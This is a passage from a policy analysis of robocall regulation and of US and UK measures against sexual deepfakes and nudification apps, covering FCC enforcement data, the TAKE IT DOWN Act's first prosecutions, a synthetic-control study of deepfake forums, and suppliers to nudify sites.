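In August 2025 the FCC removed 185 companies, then another 1,203 in a single day later that month. *Ringing in Our Fears 2025*, a report by Murray, Tracy and Mela for the consumer group PIRG, describes the removals. The FCC removed the 1,203 for deficient paperwork. They were among 2,411 companies it had warned, starting in December 2024, to correct their filings. Some may have carried scams, since companies that welcome fraudsters have little reason to fill in forms about stopping them, but others may have been careless or defunct.

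Removed companies can be replaced. Murray and colleagues counted 9,242 companies in the database a month after the removals. By 21 April 2026 the FCC counted 10,872, an increase of 1,630, which is more than it had removed. Some of the additional companies may have corrected their filings and returned, and the two counts may have used slightly different methods. Even so, the number of companies through which calls can enter the network does not seem to have stayed lower for long.

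In September 2025 PIRG found that 4,084 registered companies, or 44 per cent, reported that they had fully installed the technology, down from 4,365, or 47 per cent, a year earlier. Another 1,696 had installed it on part of their networks and 2,909 on none. The decline may partly reflect more honest reporting, because the FCC introduced a $10,000 penalty for false filings in January 2025. The count also gives a tiny reseller the same weight as a national carrier. AT&T reports only partial installation, yet it carries far more calls than hundreds of the companies that report full installation.

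### Whether the calls fell

Most public figures on robocall volume come from YouMail, which extrapolates from calls to its users. The table below lists its estimates. Figures marked "about" are calculated from percentages or daily averages that YouMail or PIRG published.

| Period | All robocalls per month | Telemarketing and scam calls per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 average | about 4.4 billion | 2.14 billion |
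| January to September 2025 average | about 4.5 billion | 2.56 billion |
| October 2025 | about 3.75 billion | not available |
| January 2026 | about 3.9 billion | not available |
| April 2026 | 4.2 billion | about 2.5 billion |
| May 2026 | 4.1 billion | 1.92 billion (new method) |
| June 2026 | 4.25 billion | about 2.0 billion (new method) |
| July 2026 | 4.35 billion | 2.13 billion (new method) |

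The 48.7 billion calls in the year to July 2026 were the lowest 12-month total since September 2022 (ConsumerAffairs, 2026) and about 8 per cent below the 2024 total. Volume was lowest in October 2025, two months after the FCC removed the 1,388 companies, which suggests the removals may have helped, but it had risen by more than 15 per cent by July. According to the Congressional Research Service, calls commonly fall after a crackdown and then recover as callers find ways around it.

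Telemarketing and scam calls, the ones people most want to stop, rose by about 20 per cent between 2024 and the first nine months of 2025, to slightly more than their 2019 average, before Congress passed the TRACED Act. There were still about 2.5 billion of them in April 2026.

Unwanted calls seemed to fall by 24 per cent in May, but YouMail had just changed how it classifies calls. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.1 Billion Robocalls in May* (2026) explains that many legitimate callers now spread their calls over tens of thousands of numbers, a tactic called snowshoeing, to avoid being flagged as spam. YouMail used to treat snowshoeing as a strong sign of a scam and now gives it less weight. As a result, its estimate of harmless notification calls jumped by 48 per cent in a month while total volume barely moved. The new method may well be more accurate, but figures from before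 and after the change can't be compared. Under the new method, unwanted calls rose by about 11 per cent between May and July.

Volume might also have been much higher without the rules. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls fell by about 11 per cent from 2021 to 2022, and credits authentication, but says the effect on total volume is hard to isolate. In CBS News' *Americans are getting 2.5 billion robocalls a month* (2025), Quilici said that robocalls declined considerably until late 2023 and then rose. The rise began around the last general deadline for authentication, in December 2023, when the system was supposed to be complete.

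Losses to phone scams, a more reliable measure than call counts, have not fallen. Americans' reported losses to scams that began with a phone call rose by 16 per cent between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. The average loss per victim was $3,690 in the first half of 2025, and WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026) gives $3,973 for the same period of 2026. These figures exclude losses to scam texts, which scammers turned to partly because of the crackdown on calls.

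Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues at the communications company Infobip conclude more bluntly in *Robocalls* (2026) that authentication has not been effective. They monitored more than 100,000 phone numbers in many countries over nine months and found that the United States was by far the largest target, despite its authentication rules. This does not show that the rules failed, since scammers may target Americans for other reasons, such as their wealth or how widely English is spoken. The researchers argue more persuasively that the system cannot fully authenticate calls that start abroad or cross older circuits, and that callers have adapted to those gaps.

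### How callers get around the rules

The simplest way for robocallers to adapt is to use real numbers. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026), they can no longer easily display other people's numbers, so they often buy their own and use millions of them to stay ahead of spam filters. One campaign in May 2026 advertised health insurance in well over 30 million calls from more than 3,000 numbers, many with the recipient's own area code. YouMail thinks the campaign may have been legal, because the recipients might have given their details to insurance comparison websites.

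A carrier can correctly give an A to a call from a scammer who rents a number, because the grade covers only whether the carrier knows its customer and whether the customer has a right to the number. Figures in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026) show how informative the grades are. TransNexus sells authentication software and collects data from hundreds of phone companies that use it.

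| Grade | What the caller's provider vouches for | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among calls with this grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The customer and the right to the number | 33.7% | 1.7% |
| B | The customer only | 6.2% | 5.2% |
| C | Neither | 8.1% | 8.7% |

A call graded A is about a fifth as likely to be a robocall as a call graded C, so the grade is useful to a spam filter. But there are so many more A calls that, on these figures, more than a third of graded robocalls have an A. TransNexus also found that the ten companies with the highest proportion of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 98.6 per cent of the calls they signed. Some of those grades may be lies, and others may be accurate grades for bad customers.

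Callers can also pick the carriers that check least. TNS, which analyses calls for phone companies, found that 85 per cent of the traffic between the largest carriers in 2025 was signed, but only 17.5 per cent of the traffic between smaller ones, according to BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers* (2026). TNS told the FCC that offenders exploit the points of entry with the weakest protections. About 54 per cent of calls in TransNexus's data arrive signed, the highest share the company has recorded, but offenders can still hide among the unsigned calls.

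In an analysis that the telecoms firm ZipDX sent to the FCC, 25 carriers accounted for 80 per cent of the illegal calls it examined, and 45 accounted for 90 per cent of the problematic ones. If that holds generally, well under 1 per cent of registered companies carry most of the illegal calls. These carriers would be a weaker chokepoint than the single supplier of chip-making machines, because anyone can set up a small internet-calling company. The FCC must therefore remove bad carriers faster than new ones appear.

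Other carriers could refuse the calls but often don't. The National Consumer Law Center gave the FCC the example of SK Teleco. Downstream carriers knew that numerous tracebacks had identified it as a source of scam calls, and they kept accepting its traffic. The California Attorney General says that four companies continued to transmit millions of suspected illegal robocalls despite notices and warnings. Carriers earn money from the volume of calls they handle, and the losses from fraud fall on someone else, so carriers too need a reason to fear punishment if they are to turn away a busy customer.

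### What small carriers and lawful callers pay

Cost explains much of the gap between large and small carriers. Many small companies still run older, non-internet equipment that cannot handle signed calls, and replacing it is expensive relative to their revenue. TNS (2026) says that they "face a fundamentally different financial calculus". Some have no equipment of their own to upgrade. Breezeline, a cable company operating in about 14 states, told the FCC that it does not control the network infrastructure it would need. X2nSat, which sells satellite phone service mainly to hospitals and utilities, has not installed call signing either, though fraudsters seem unlikely to use its service.

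Exempting small companies would reduce their burden, but it would also attract scammers to them. State attorneys general told the FCC in 2026 that smaller providers often facilitate illegal calls and that lighter rules would make them more attractive to offenders, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes for Stronger Rules to Combat Illegal Robocalls*. A narrower exemption, for companies that cannot originate high volumes of calls, might avoid most of the problem, though the FCC would have to check their call volumes.

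The House version of the Foreign Robocall Elimination Act, which Congress is considering, would require phone companies to post a bond before doing business. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this could push companies and their insurers to do more to prevent scam traffic. A bond would also address uncollectable fines, since the money would be available in advance, but it would burden an honest start-up more than AT&T.

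The rules also burden lawful callers. A doctor may call a patient from a personal phone and display the office number, and a domestic violence shelter may need to hide its number. If the phone company cannot confirm that the caller has the right to use the displayed number, the call may get a lower grade and a spam label. Snowshoeing, or spreading calls across many numbers, has spread among legitimate callers, which suggests that many already fear those labels. By renting thousands of numbers, these callers make it harder for filters to tell them from scammers.

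### The FCC's 2026 proposals

The FCC's 2026 proposals mostly respond to callers who rent real numbers and carriers that don't vet them. In April it asked for comments on what information originating companies should have to collect about new and renewing customers, and how they should verify and recheck it. State attorneys general supported these identity checks and wanted extra monitoring of customers who buy high-volume services.

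In May the FCC proposed much more detailed checks on carriers. Before taking traffic from an upstream provider, a company would have to collect evidence of the provider's legal name, real street address, bank details and any recent investigations. It would also need copies of the leaders' government identification and the names of everyone who owns at least 10 per cent of the provider. The company would have to verify this information, monitor the provider's traffic and act on signs of trouble. The FCC also wants to remove the "high volume" threshold from the existing duty on illegal traffic, so that the duty covers every illegal call.

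The FCC is stricter with carriers than with ordinary customers because it is feasible to check the owners of every carrier but not to check every subscriber. There were 10,872 registered providers in April 2026 and about 471 million phone connections in mid-2024. The requirement for a real address and named owners is also meant to stop a banned operator from returning under a new company name.

The May proposals would also tighten authentication. The FCC would define the three grades in its own rules, which now rely on industry standards, and specify when a company may not award them. It would repeal the remaining extensions and bar companies from accepting unsigned calls on internet-based networks. The checks on carriers would take effect at least 12 months after the FCC publishes final rules. In September, attorneys general were still urging the FCC to adopt stricter vetting, arguing that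 some phone companies look the other way because it is profitable, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes FCC to Stop Phone Companies* (2026).

*FCC Proposes Robocall Scorecard to Measure Provider Performance* (Keith, 2026) describes another proposal, a public score for how effectively each provider tackles illegal calls. This could be valuable if it measures the illegal calls a company lets through. A score based on whether the company has filed its paperwork would have the same weakness as the database.

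Privacy is the main objection to the customer checks. Techdirt's *16 Groups Warn FCC's New 'Robocall Plan' Is Really About Dramatically Undermining Privacy* (2026) reports that 16 organisations have criticised the FCC's plan on these grounds. People who need a phone number that can't be traced to them, such as those escaping a violent partner, have reason to worry about proving their identity to a company that stores the proof. Limiting strict checks to customers who place thousands of calls a day would protect most of these people and still cover the robocallers. The FCC says it does not want its rules to create new risks by requiring companies to collect sensitive data without safeguards.

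On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to require new certifications, focused on national security, from internet-calling companies that get American phone numbers directly, including those that already have access (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). The order also bars China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access. Mack (2026) describes it as a measure against both robocalls and Chinese espionage (*FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). China's commerce ministry called it malicious and without factual basis (The Straits Times, *China slams 'malicious' US ban on telecom firms' phone number access*, 2026).

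Controlling access to phone numbers makes sense now that callers rent them by the thousand. But the restriction covers only direct access, and many callers get their numbers from a carrier or reseller that already holds a supply. For those callers, the new certifications will matter only if the companies renting out the numbers check who is asking for them.

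## Criminal penalties for sexual deepfakes

Congress restricted robocallers in 1991 but didn't require phone companies to authenticate calls until 2019. For sexual deepfakes, it put the rules for users and platforms into one law, the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The criminal penalties took effect when President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025, but websites had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process, so for the first year only the rules for users were in force.

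### What the Act forbids

The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable person online. A digital forgery is an intimate image, made or altered with AI or other software, that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that she did not consent to its publication, that she had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting, and that the content is not a matter of public concern. They must also prove that the publisher meant to harm her or did harm her. If the image shows a child, they must instead prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate or harass the child, or to arouse someone sexually.

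The maximum sentence is two years in prison for an image of an adult and three for an image of a child. Threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if it shows a child. Courts must also order offenders to compensate victims and to forfeit their earnings from the crime and the equipment they used. Similar rules cover real intimate images.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not make it a crime to create a sexual deepfake and keep it, or to look at one that someone else made. The Act also doesn't define "publish", and a court might not count sending an image to one person by email or direct message as publishing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). A picture that looks plainly fake is not a digital forgery under the Act, even if it humiliates the person in it.

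### The first prosecutions

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. According to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025 with real and AI-generated nude images. He sent fake videos of one woman to her co-workers and posted fake sexual images of boys from his community. In April 2026 he pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene images of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries.

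Local police had caught Strahler before the Act existed. *Fake Images and Real Victims*, Beck's review of the first cases, reports that officers questioned him two days after one woman complained, and that he admitted sending the messages. They arrested him for a municipal offence and served him with an order to stay away from her. Three months later, one of her co-workers began receiving the images. Strahler knew that the police could identify him, and he carried on after another warning. He was a determined offender, although he had so far faced only light punishment.

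Strahler later received a 15-year sentence, the Ohio station WHIO-TV reported. The Act allows at most two years for publishing a forgery of an adult, so at least 13 of the 15 years must come from older laws. Prison can reduce harm even from offenders whom no threat would deter, because it stops them while they are inside. But prosecutors could have imprisoned Strahler for a long time without the new offence.

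The Act matters more in the next two cases, where it is the only charge. The Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* announced them in May 2026:

- Cornelius Shannon, 51, of New Jersey, allegedly published at least 360 albums of deepfakes showing about 90 women. People viewed them millions of times.
- Arturo Hernandez, 20, of Texas, allegedly published about 113 albums showing about 50 women, some of them private individuals. They had nearly a million views.

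Prosecutors say that both men posted all of this after the Act took effect. If so, the threat of two years in prison did not stop them. They may not have known about the law, or may not have expected anyone to enforce it. According to Beck, the FBI linked Shannon to his account by comparing his profile picture with his motor vehicle records. A man who expected a police investigation would be unlikely to have used a picture of his own face. The arrests may show other posters that the law exists and is enforced.

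Beck counted three defendants under the Act by mid-July 2026 and thinks it has been useful against the most prolific offenders. He is less sure that it can prevent an ex-boyfriend or classmate from making a few images of one person. Prosecutors have also used the offence as grounds for seizing the domain names of two deepfake websites.

### Measuring what happened on three forums

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2025), the Princeton researchers Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tried to measure whether people posted fewer sexual deepfakes once the Act was likely to become law. They followed three websites from 1 November 2024 to 30 September 2025 and chose 28 April 2025 as the turning point, because the House of Representatives passed the bill that day and Trump had already indicated that he would sign it.

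A week later, on 5 May, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sharing sexual deepfakes, shut down. It blamed a "critical service provider" that had permanently ended its service. Some reporting suggested a connection with the bill, but nobody has confirmed one. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat the vote and the closure as a single event.

One of the three websites is 4chan, an anonymous message board. The researchers withheld the names of the other two, large forums for sexual material, so as not to send them visitors. They took three weekly measures:

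- New posts in the categories where people share sexual deepfakes.
- Newly active contributors, meaning people who had posted nothing for two months. 4chan's users are anonymous, so this measure covers only the other two sites.
- Requests, for which they counted posts on a 4chan board where users ask for sexual material.

In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts on a 4chan board, 86.1 per cent asked for a sexual deepfake. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, whom the posters described as girlfriends, wives, co-workers and classmates. If the sample is representative, users opened about 36,000 such threads on the board in 11 months.

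### How a synthetic control works

The researchers needed an estimate of how much people would have posted without the vote and the closure. The synthetic control method builds that estimate from things that the event should not have affected, in this case the same website's other pornographic categories. It has four steps:

1. Collect the weekly counts for the deepfake category and for each of the other categories, known as donors.
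2. Give each donor a weight, so that the weighted average of the donors follows the deepfake category as closely as possible before the event. No weight may be negative, and together they must add up to 1.
3. Keep the same weights and calculate the weighted average for each week after the event. This is the synthetic control.
4. Subtract it from the real count. The difference is the estimated effect.

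As a formula, the effect in week t is:

gap(t) = Y(t) − [w₁X₁(t) + w₂X₂(t) + … ]

Y is the count in the deepfake category, the Xs are the counts in the donor categories and the ws are their weights. As an invented example, suppose the deepfake category gets 100 posts a week before the event, while two donors get 80 and 140. Weights of two-thirds and one-third reproduce the 100. After the event the donors rise to 90 and 150, so the synthetic control rises to 110. If the deepfake category actually gets 150 posts, the estimated effect is 40 extra posts a week, compared with 50 from a simple before-and-after comparison.

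A gap could still appear by chance. To test for this, the researchers repeated the calculation for each donor category as if the event had hit that category instead. They then ranked all the categories by the size of their errors after the event relative to before it. If the deepfake category ranks first of 27, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 27, or 0.037. With only ten usable categories on 4chan, the probability could not fall below 0.10, however large the change.

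The table gives their results. The fourth column compares each gap with the category's average weekly posts over all 48 weeks, calculated from the totals that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report.

| Site and category | Weekly measure | Average gap after the event | Gap relative to average weekly posts | Rank | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | about 32% | 1 of 10 | 0.10 |
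| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | about 47% | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | New contributors | +111 | n/a | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | about 11% | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | n/a | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | about 8% | 23 of 43 | 0.54 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | about −13% | 8 of 48 | 0.17 |

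If one accepts the 4chan result, posting rose faster than in the synthetic control in five of the seven rows, by more than chance would easily explain. The only fall, in posts about celebrities on Website B, could well be due to chance.

### Whether the Act moved the posts or failed to stop them

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that regulatory pressure mostly shifted activity from one place to another. The closure of MrDeepfakes must have sent some people elsewhere, but displacement seems to explain only the smaller part of the growth on other sites. MrDeepfakes received 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. Website A alone gained 737 posts a week over its synthetic control, more than five times as many. MrDeepfakes had only 1,880 contributors in total, while Website A gained 111 more new contributors a week than its synthetic control. That adds up to more than 2,500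 over the 23 weeks after the vote, though some of these may be the same people returning after a break.

Most of the growth therefore probably came from people who were never on MrDeepfakes. Better and easier AI tools are an obvious possible cause. The synthetic control cannot remove their influence, because they boost deepfakes far more than the ordinary pornography used for comparison. A rise caused by new software would look the same in these results as one caused by the Act.

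Website A's fakes section also began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote, so neither the vote nor the closure can have started the rise. The researchers reran the analysis from 16 March, when websites had to submit risk assessments under the UK's Online Safety Act, and the gap stood out much more clearly from the earlier weeks. They suggest that users may have been anticipating the American law or reacting to the British one. Neither explains well why users would post more, and an unrelated cause remains possible.

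The figures for the other two sites may also be misleading. An incident took 4chan offline from 14 April until 25 April, three days before the vote, so part of the gap could reflect how quickly different boards recovered. On Website B, users choose their own labels. Some may have switched from tagging their posts as celebrities or fakes to tagging them as AI-generated, which would lower one row of the table and raise another. The AI-generated label presumably also covers pictures of people who do not exist.

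The study also shows how people behaved when the law had passed but there was almost no visible enforcement. It ended on 30 September 2025, more than six months before the first conviction and almost eight months before the removal duty began. The researchers saw no evidence that anyone was taking images down on any of the three sites.

Even so, the results count against the hope that passing the Act would quickly frighten a large share of posters into stopping. They can't rule out a smaller effect. For example, if posting would have grown by 60 per cent without the Act and grew by 50 per cent with it, the counts would still rise.

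The displacement that the researchers describe has precedents. Two large sex-advertising websites closed in 2018, shortly after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Research that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women, and advertisements on offshore sites increased significantly within months. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum.

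### How small the threat was

Becker's condition for offending helps explain why the Act had so little visible effect. Website A's fakes section had 10,941 contributors during the 48 weeks. Even if all three people charged by July 2026 had been among them and each had received the Act's maximum of two years, the average contributor would have faced about a 1 in 3,600 chance of punishment and an expected sentence of about five hours.

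That figure is only an illustration. Many contributors live outside the United States and face no risk from its prosecutors, so the risk to American contributors would be higher. Federal prosecutors will bring more cases, and state prosecutors can bring their own. By 2023, 48 states had some law against sharing intimate images without consent, although not all of these laws mention fakes. For many Americans, therefore, the Act mainly let the FBI and federal prosecutors pursue conduct that was already illegal, which raises the chance of punishment only if they use that power.

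People who make requests on 4chan might be unusually easy to deter if they could be found. A man who asks strangers to make a fake nude image of his co-worker has a job, and perhaps a marriage, to lose. Nagin thinks arrest is effective because of the loss of standing it brings. That loss would be severe for this man, but only if someone learned who he was, and 4chan is anonymous. The Act also doesn't reach his request, because it covers publishing an image, not asking for one. Other laws would determine whether he could be guilty of helping the person who publishes it.

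Companies seem to have been easier to influence. Civitai, a large AI image-generation platform long used to make sexual deepfakes, changed its policies in the days before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro describe this as a response to the expected scrutiny. If the provider that dropped MrDeepfakes was also reacting to the bill, then the Act closed a major website before becoming law. This would fit Kraakman's case for regulating gatekeepers.

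### What a survey can say about deterrence

The number of people harmed would be a better measure than the number of posts. In May and June 2023, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries about sexual deepfakes. Overall, 2.2 per cent said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake of them, and 1.8 per cent said they had done one of these things to someone else. Some of the highest figures came from countries with relevant laws. In South Korea, which prohibited such images, 3.1 per cent reported being victims, as did 3.7 per cent in Australia, where some states prohibited them. In Belgium, which had no specific legal protection, only 0.3 per cent reported doing any of these things to someone else.

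The survey paper treats the reports from countries with laws as a sign that the laws do not deter people adequately. The survey cannot show this, because countries where deepfakes are a bigger problem may be more likely to pass laws against them. Much the same problem misled early research on deterrence that compared crime and punishment across American states. South Korea might have had more victims without its law, and there is no earlier survey for comparison.

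The questions also asked about anything since the respondent turned 18, so some of the incidents may have happened before a country's law existed. With about 1,600 people in each country, 1.8 per cent is only 29 people, so a few dishonest or mistaken answers could reorder the countries. People may be less willing to admit something their country treats as a crime, which would make laws look more effective than they are.

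Victims may also not know that someone has made a deepfake of them. Men were about twice as likely as women to say that someone had created a sexual deepfake of them (1.6 per cent against 0.7 per cent), although studies of deepfake websites find that the people in the images are overwhelmingly women. A woman whose picture a colleague has posted on an anonymous forum may never find out, and a survey would not count her as a victim.

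The survey is more useful as evidence about norms. In every country, respondents mostly thought it reasonable to be upset when someone makes a fake of you without permission. They also thought that sharing sexual deepfakes deserved criminal punishment more than viewing them did. A law against publishing them therefore matches what most people already believe, and may do little to change their minds. There may be more room to change minds about viewing, because people condemn it less and more of them do it. About 6.2 per cent said they had watched a celebrity deepfake, and 0.6 per cent said they had made one of an ordinary person.

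To test whether criminal penalties deter people, researchers would need to ask the same survey questions in several countries every year and compare countries that pass a law with countries that do not. The comparison would work only if people answered honestly and the samples were much larger.

### Removing reported images

Under the Act, someone who appears in an intimate image published without consent can ask the website to take it down, even if the threat of punishment did not deter the person who posted it. The request must identify the image, explain in good faith that the publication was not consensual, and include a signature and contact details. The website then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies that it knows about. This duty covers websites and apps that mainly host what users post, and those that regularly publish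 such images, but not email or broadband providers.

The FTC (2026) started enforcing this on 19 May and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests. The week before, its chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit, Snapchat and X, to remind them of the deadline. Companies like these resemble the lawful telemarketers who check the Do Not Call list. At up to $53,088 per violation, a platform that ignored thousands of requests could face very large penalties.

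The duty will do much less on the three forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied:

| Site | How it appears to treat removal requests | Why the duty may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Website A | Ignores them and offers no way to make one | Its registration and hosting records point to Belize |
| Website B | Seems to honour them, and lists over 700 entries whose material it will not host | A victim must first find the image |
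| 4chan | Explains how to submit one | Posts disappear within days, often before anyone can act on a request |

The Act's definition of a platform also does not seem to cover companies that rent out servers and domain names, so the FTC probably could not use the removal duty to make a supplier stop serving Website A. The closure of MrDeepfakes suggests that a supplier's decision can matter more than a site's willingness to comply.

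Removal is likely to help most on ordinary social networks. A fake shared among a victim's classmates on a mainstream app harms her in front of people she knows, and the app's owner can delete it. She is also more likely to hear about it there. Removal still starts only after the image is public, and 48 hours is long enough for many people to save a copy.

### What the Act costs lawful users

The criminal offence places little burden on lawful users, because hardly anyone has an honest reason to publish a realistic sexual fake of a real person without consent. The Act also exempts disclosures to police, courts and doctors, and does not cover matters of public concern. L is therefore close to zero in the expression for the net effect of a rule, so the offence needs to prevent only a little harm to be worth having. This is an important difference from the consent rule for robocalls. The main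 drawback is the police and court time each case takes.

The removal duty could harm lawful users more. A platform that keeps an image up after a valid request risks a penalty, but the Act protects it from claims if it removes a lawful image in good faith, so its safest course is to delete whatever anyone reports. The removal rules also don't repeat the exception for matters of public concern, so a newsworthy photograph could be removed along with abusive images. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, raises serious free-speech and due-process concerns about the law and criticises Congress for passing it with minimal debate. How much lawful material platforms remove will depend on how many false requests they receive and how carefully they check them, and the 48-hour limit discourages careful checking.

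The Congressional Research Service warned that a court could conclude that platforms need not remove fakes at all, because the criminal part of the Act refers separately to intimate images and digital forgeries, while the removal part mentions only intimate images. But the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate image, which suggests that the removal duty does cover fakes. Platforms might also argue that Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, shields them from the FTC.

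The FTC has acted as though the duty covers fakes. On 20 May 2026, a day after enforcement began, it sent warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC objected that the companies gave victims no way to request the removal of images on their platforms. A company could meet that objection by adding a request form and answering requests within 48 hours, while still selling its nudify tool. No lawsuit or fine seems to have followed the letters so far.

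## Action against nudification apps and their suppliers

The FTC's warning letters of May 2026 did not require nudification companies to stop selling their tools. City lawyers, a British regulator and Minnesota's legislature have acted against the apps directly, while state attorneys general have pressed the companies that help people find and pay for them.

### What the apps do and what they depend on

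On a nudification website, the customer uploads a photograph of a clothed person, and an AI model generates an image of what the body might look like underneath. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 of these websites in July 2024. Eighteen worked this way, and nine could also show the person in a sexual act. All but one specialised in images of women. Ten mentioned that the user needed the pictured person's consent, three of them only in their terms of service. A website cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it has consented.

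*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps the 11 kinds of technology that the apps and their users rely on. The table groups them by role. The figures come from *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), for which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, surveyed 181 websites.

| Role | Kinds of technology | An indication of scale |
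|---|---|---|
| Making images | Training datasets, AI models, apps and other interfaces | Nearly 35,000 downloadable models customised to reproduce real people's likenesses |
| Sharing images | Distribution channels, such as social networks and deepfake sites | Two Telegram channels with about 74,000 members each |
| Finding the tools | Deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores | Search engines supplied 25% of visits to the ten largest sites |
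| Keeping the tools running | Developer platforms, and critical services such as hosting and login | One company, Cloudflare, served 104 of the 181 sites |
| Taking payment | Card and cryptocurrency processors | 24 of the 181 sites mentioned cryptocurrency, probably an undercount |

In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos and Mantzarlis found a similar concentration of suppliers in a separate sample in 2025. Amazon or Cloudflare, a company that speeds up websites and protects them from attack, served 62 of their 85 sites, and customers could log in to 53 of them with a Google account. Withdrawing these mainstream services looks like a way to disrupt many sites at once. The suppliers also have little money at stake, because the whole industry turns over up to $36 million a year, according to Indicator, which published the analysis.

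ISD thinks action by a few providers could disrupt much of the market, but warns that operators can quickly move to another provider. Many operators run several sites. Among 28 sites that ISD examined closely, it found at least 12 groups of domains that appeared to share an operator. One of the busiest services is registered as a company in England and Belize, and its terms of service are under Estonian law.

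Payments to these sites can be hard to block. Some sites display a familiar card checkout but convert the payment into cryptocurrency, so the customer's bank may not know what the payment is for. One site with more than a million visitors a month recruits people to accept customers' money through personal accounts on services such as Venmo, promising them $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

Estimates of traffic differ widely. ISD counted 40.1 million unique visitors a month across the 181 sites it studied between December 2025 and March 2026. The ten largest had about 54 million visits a month. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) gives just over 10 million visits in October 2025 for ten leading sites. The main reason for the gap is probably that ISD also included face-swapping and image-editing tools that lack safeguards, which many people use for purposes other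 than nudification.

Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found that only five explicitly apply to technology companies. The rest mostly punish individuals who make, request or share the images. Two of the five, in California and New York, concern platforms and websites where the images appear, and the other three, in Tennessee, Arkansas and Texas, concern the tools that make them.

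### Lawsuits, fines and seizures

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites in August 2024 and later added more. In an interview in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026), Chiu said victims have almost no legal recourse, partly because it is nearly impossible to tell which website made an image. By February 2026 the city had served eight defendants and settled with two, and 11 websites had shut down, "at least in California". The city expected default judgments, which courts issue when a defendant does not respond, against at least three others. These may be hard to collect from companies abroad, as robocall fines are.

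Visits to ten other sites that Indicator tracked rose by 4 per cent in the six months to October 2025. During that period, San Francisco announced closures and Meta sued a company behind a network of nudification apps. Visits to Clothoff, one of the best-known services, more than doubled from their average for the preceding winter and spring. These figures probably make enforcement look slightly less effective than it was. If Indicator picked the ten sites because they were popular in October, the sample would leave out any that had shut down or shrunk. Traffic might also have grown faster without the lawsuits.

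Itai Tech, one of the companies facing a default judgment in San Francisco, also ran Undress.cc. In November 2025 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, fined the company £50,000 for failing to check visitors' ages and £5,000 for not answering a request for information (Ofcom, 2025). Sites that show pornography in the UK must confirm that users are adults. Itai Tech could have kept selling fake nudes to adults under the age-check rule by adding a check. Instead it blocked British visitors soon after the investigation began, and Ofcom took this into account when it set the fine.

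The block made one site unavailable to people with a British internet address. On 1 April 2026, ISD could still reach 163 of its 181 sites from the UK. Only two of the 163 verified that users were adults, 61 asked users to click a button saying they were adults, and 100 had no age check.

In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized the domain names CFake.com and SOCFake.com, its first domain seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Both sites published fake sexual images of famous women but did not offer a tool for making them. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that CFake had about 300,000 images, 200,000 user accounts and 4 million views a month. Italian police started the case and passed evidence to France, where police arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice and accused him of helping to run CFake. The arrest may matter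 more than the seizure, because an operator who loses a domain name can register another within minutes, though the new site would have to win back its audience. There seem to be no published figures on where CFake's users went.

### Advertisements, app stores and model libraries

Meta announced new measures against nudification advertisements in June 2025, along with its lawsuit. Indicator still found at least 9,156 more on Facebook and Instagram between 10 September and early December, about 108 a day. That brought its count for the year to more than 25,000, which implies an average of about 63 a day before 10 September. The increase may only mean that Indicator searched harder. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026) reports at least 4,431 more that appeared after 4 December. Some of these seemed to be scams that never delivered the promised nudes.

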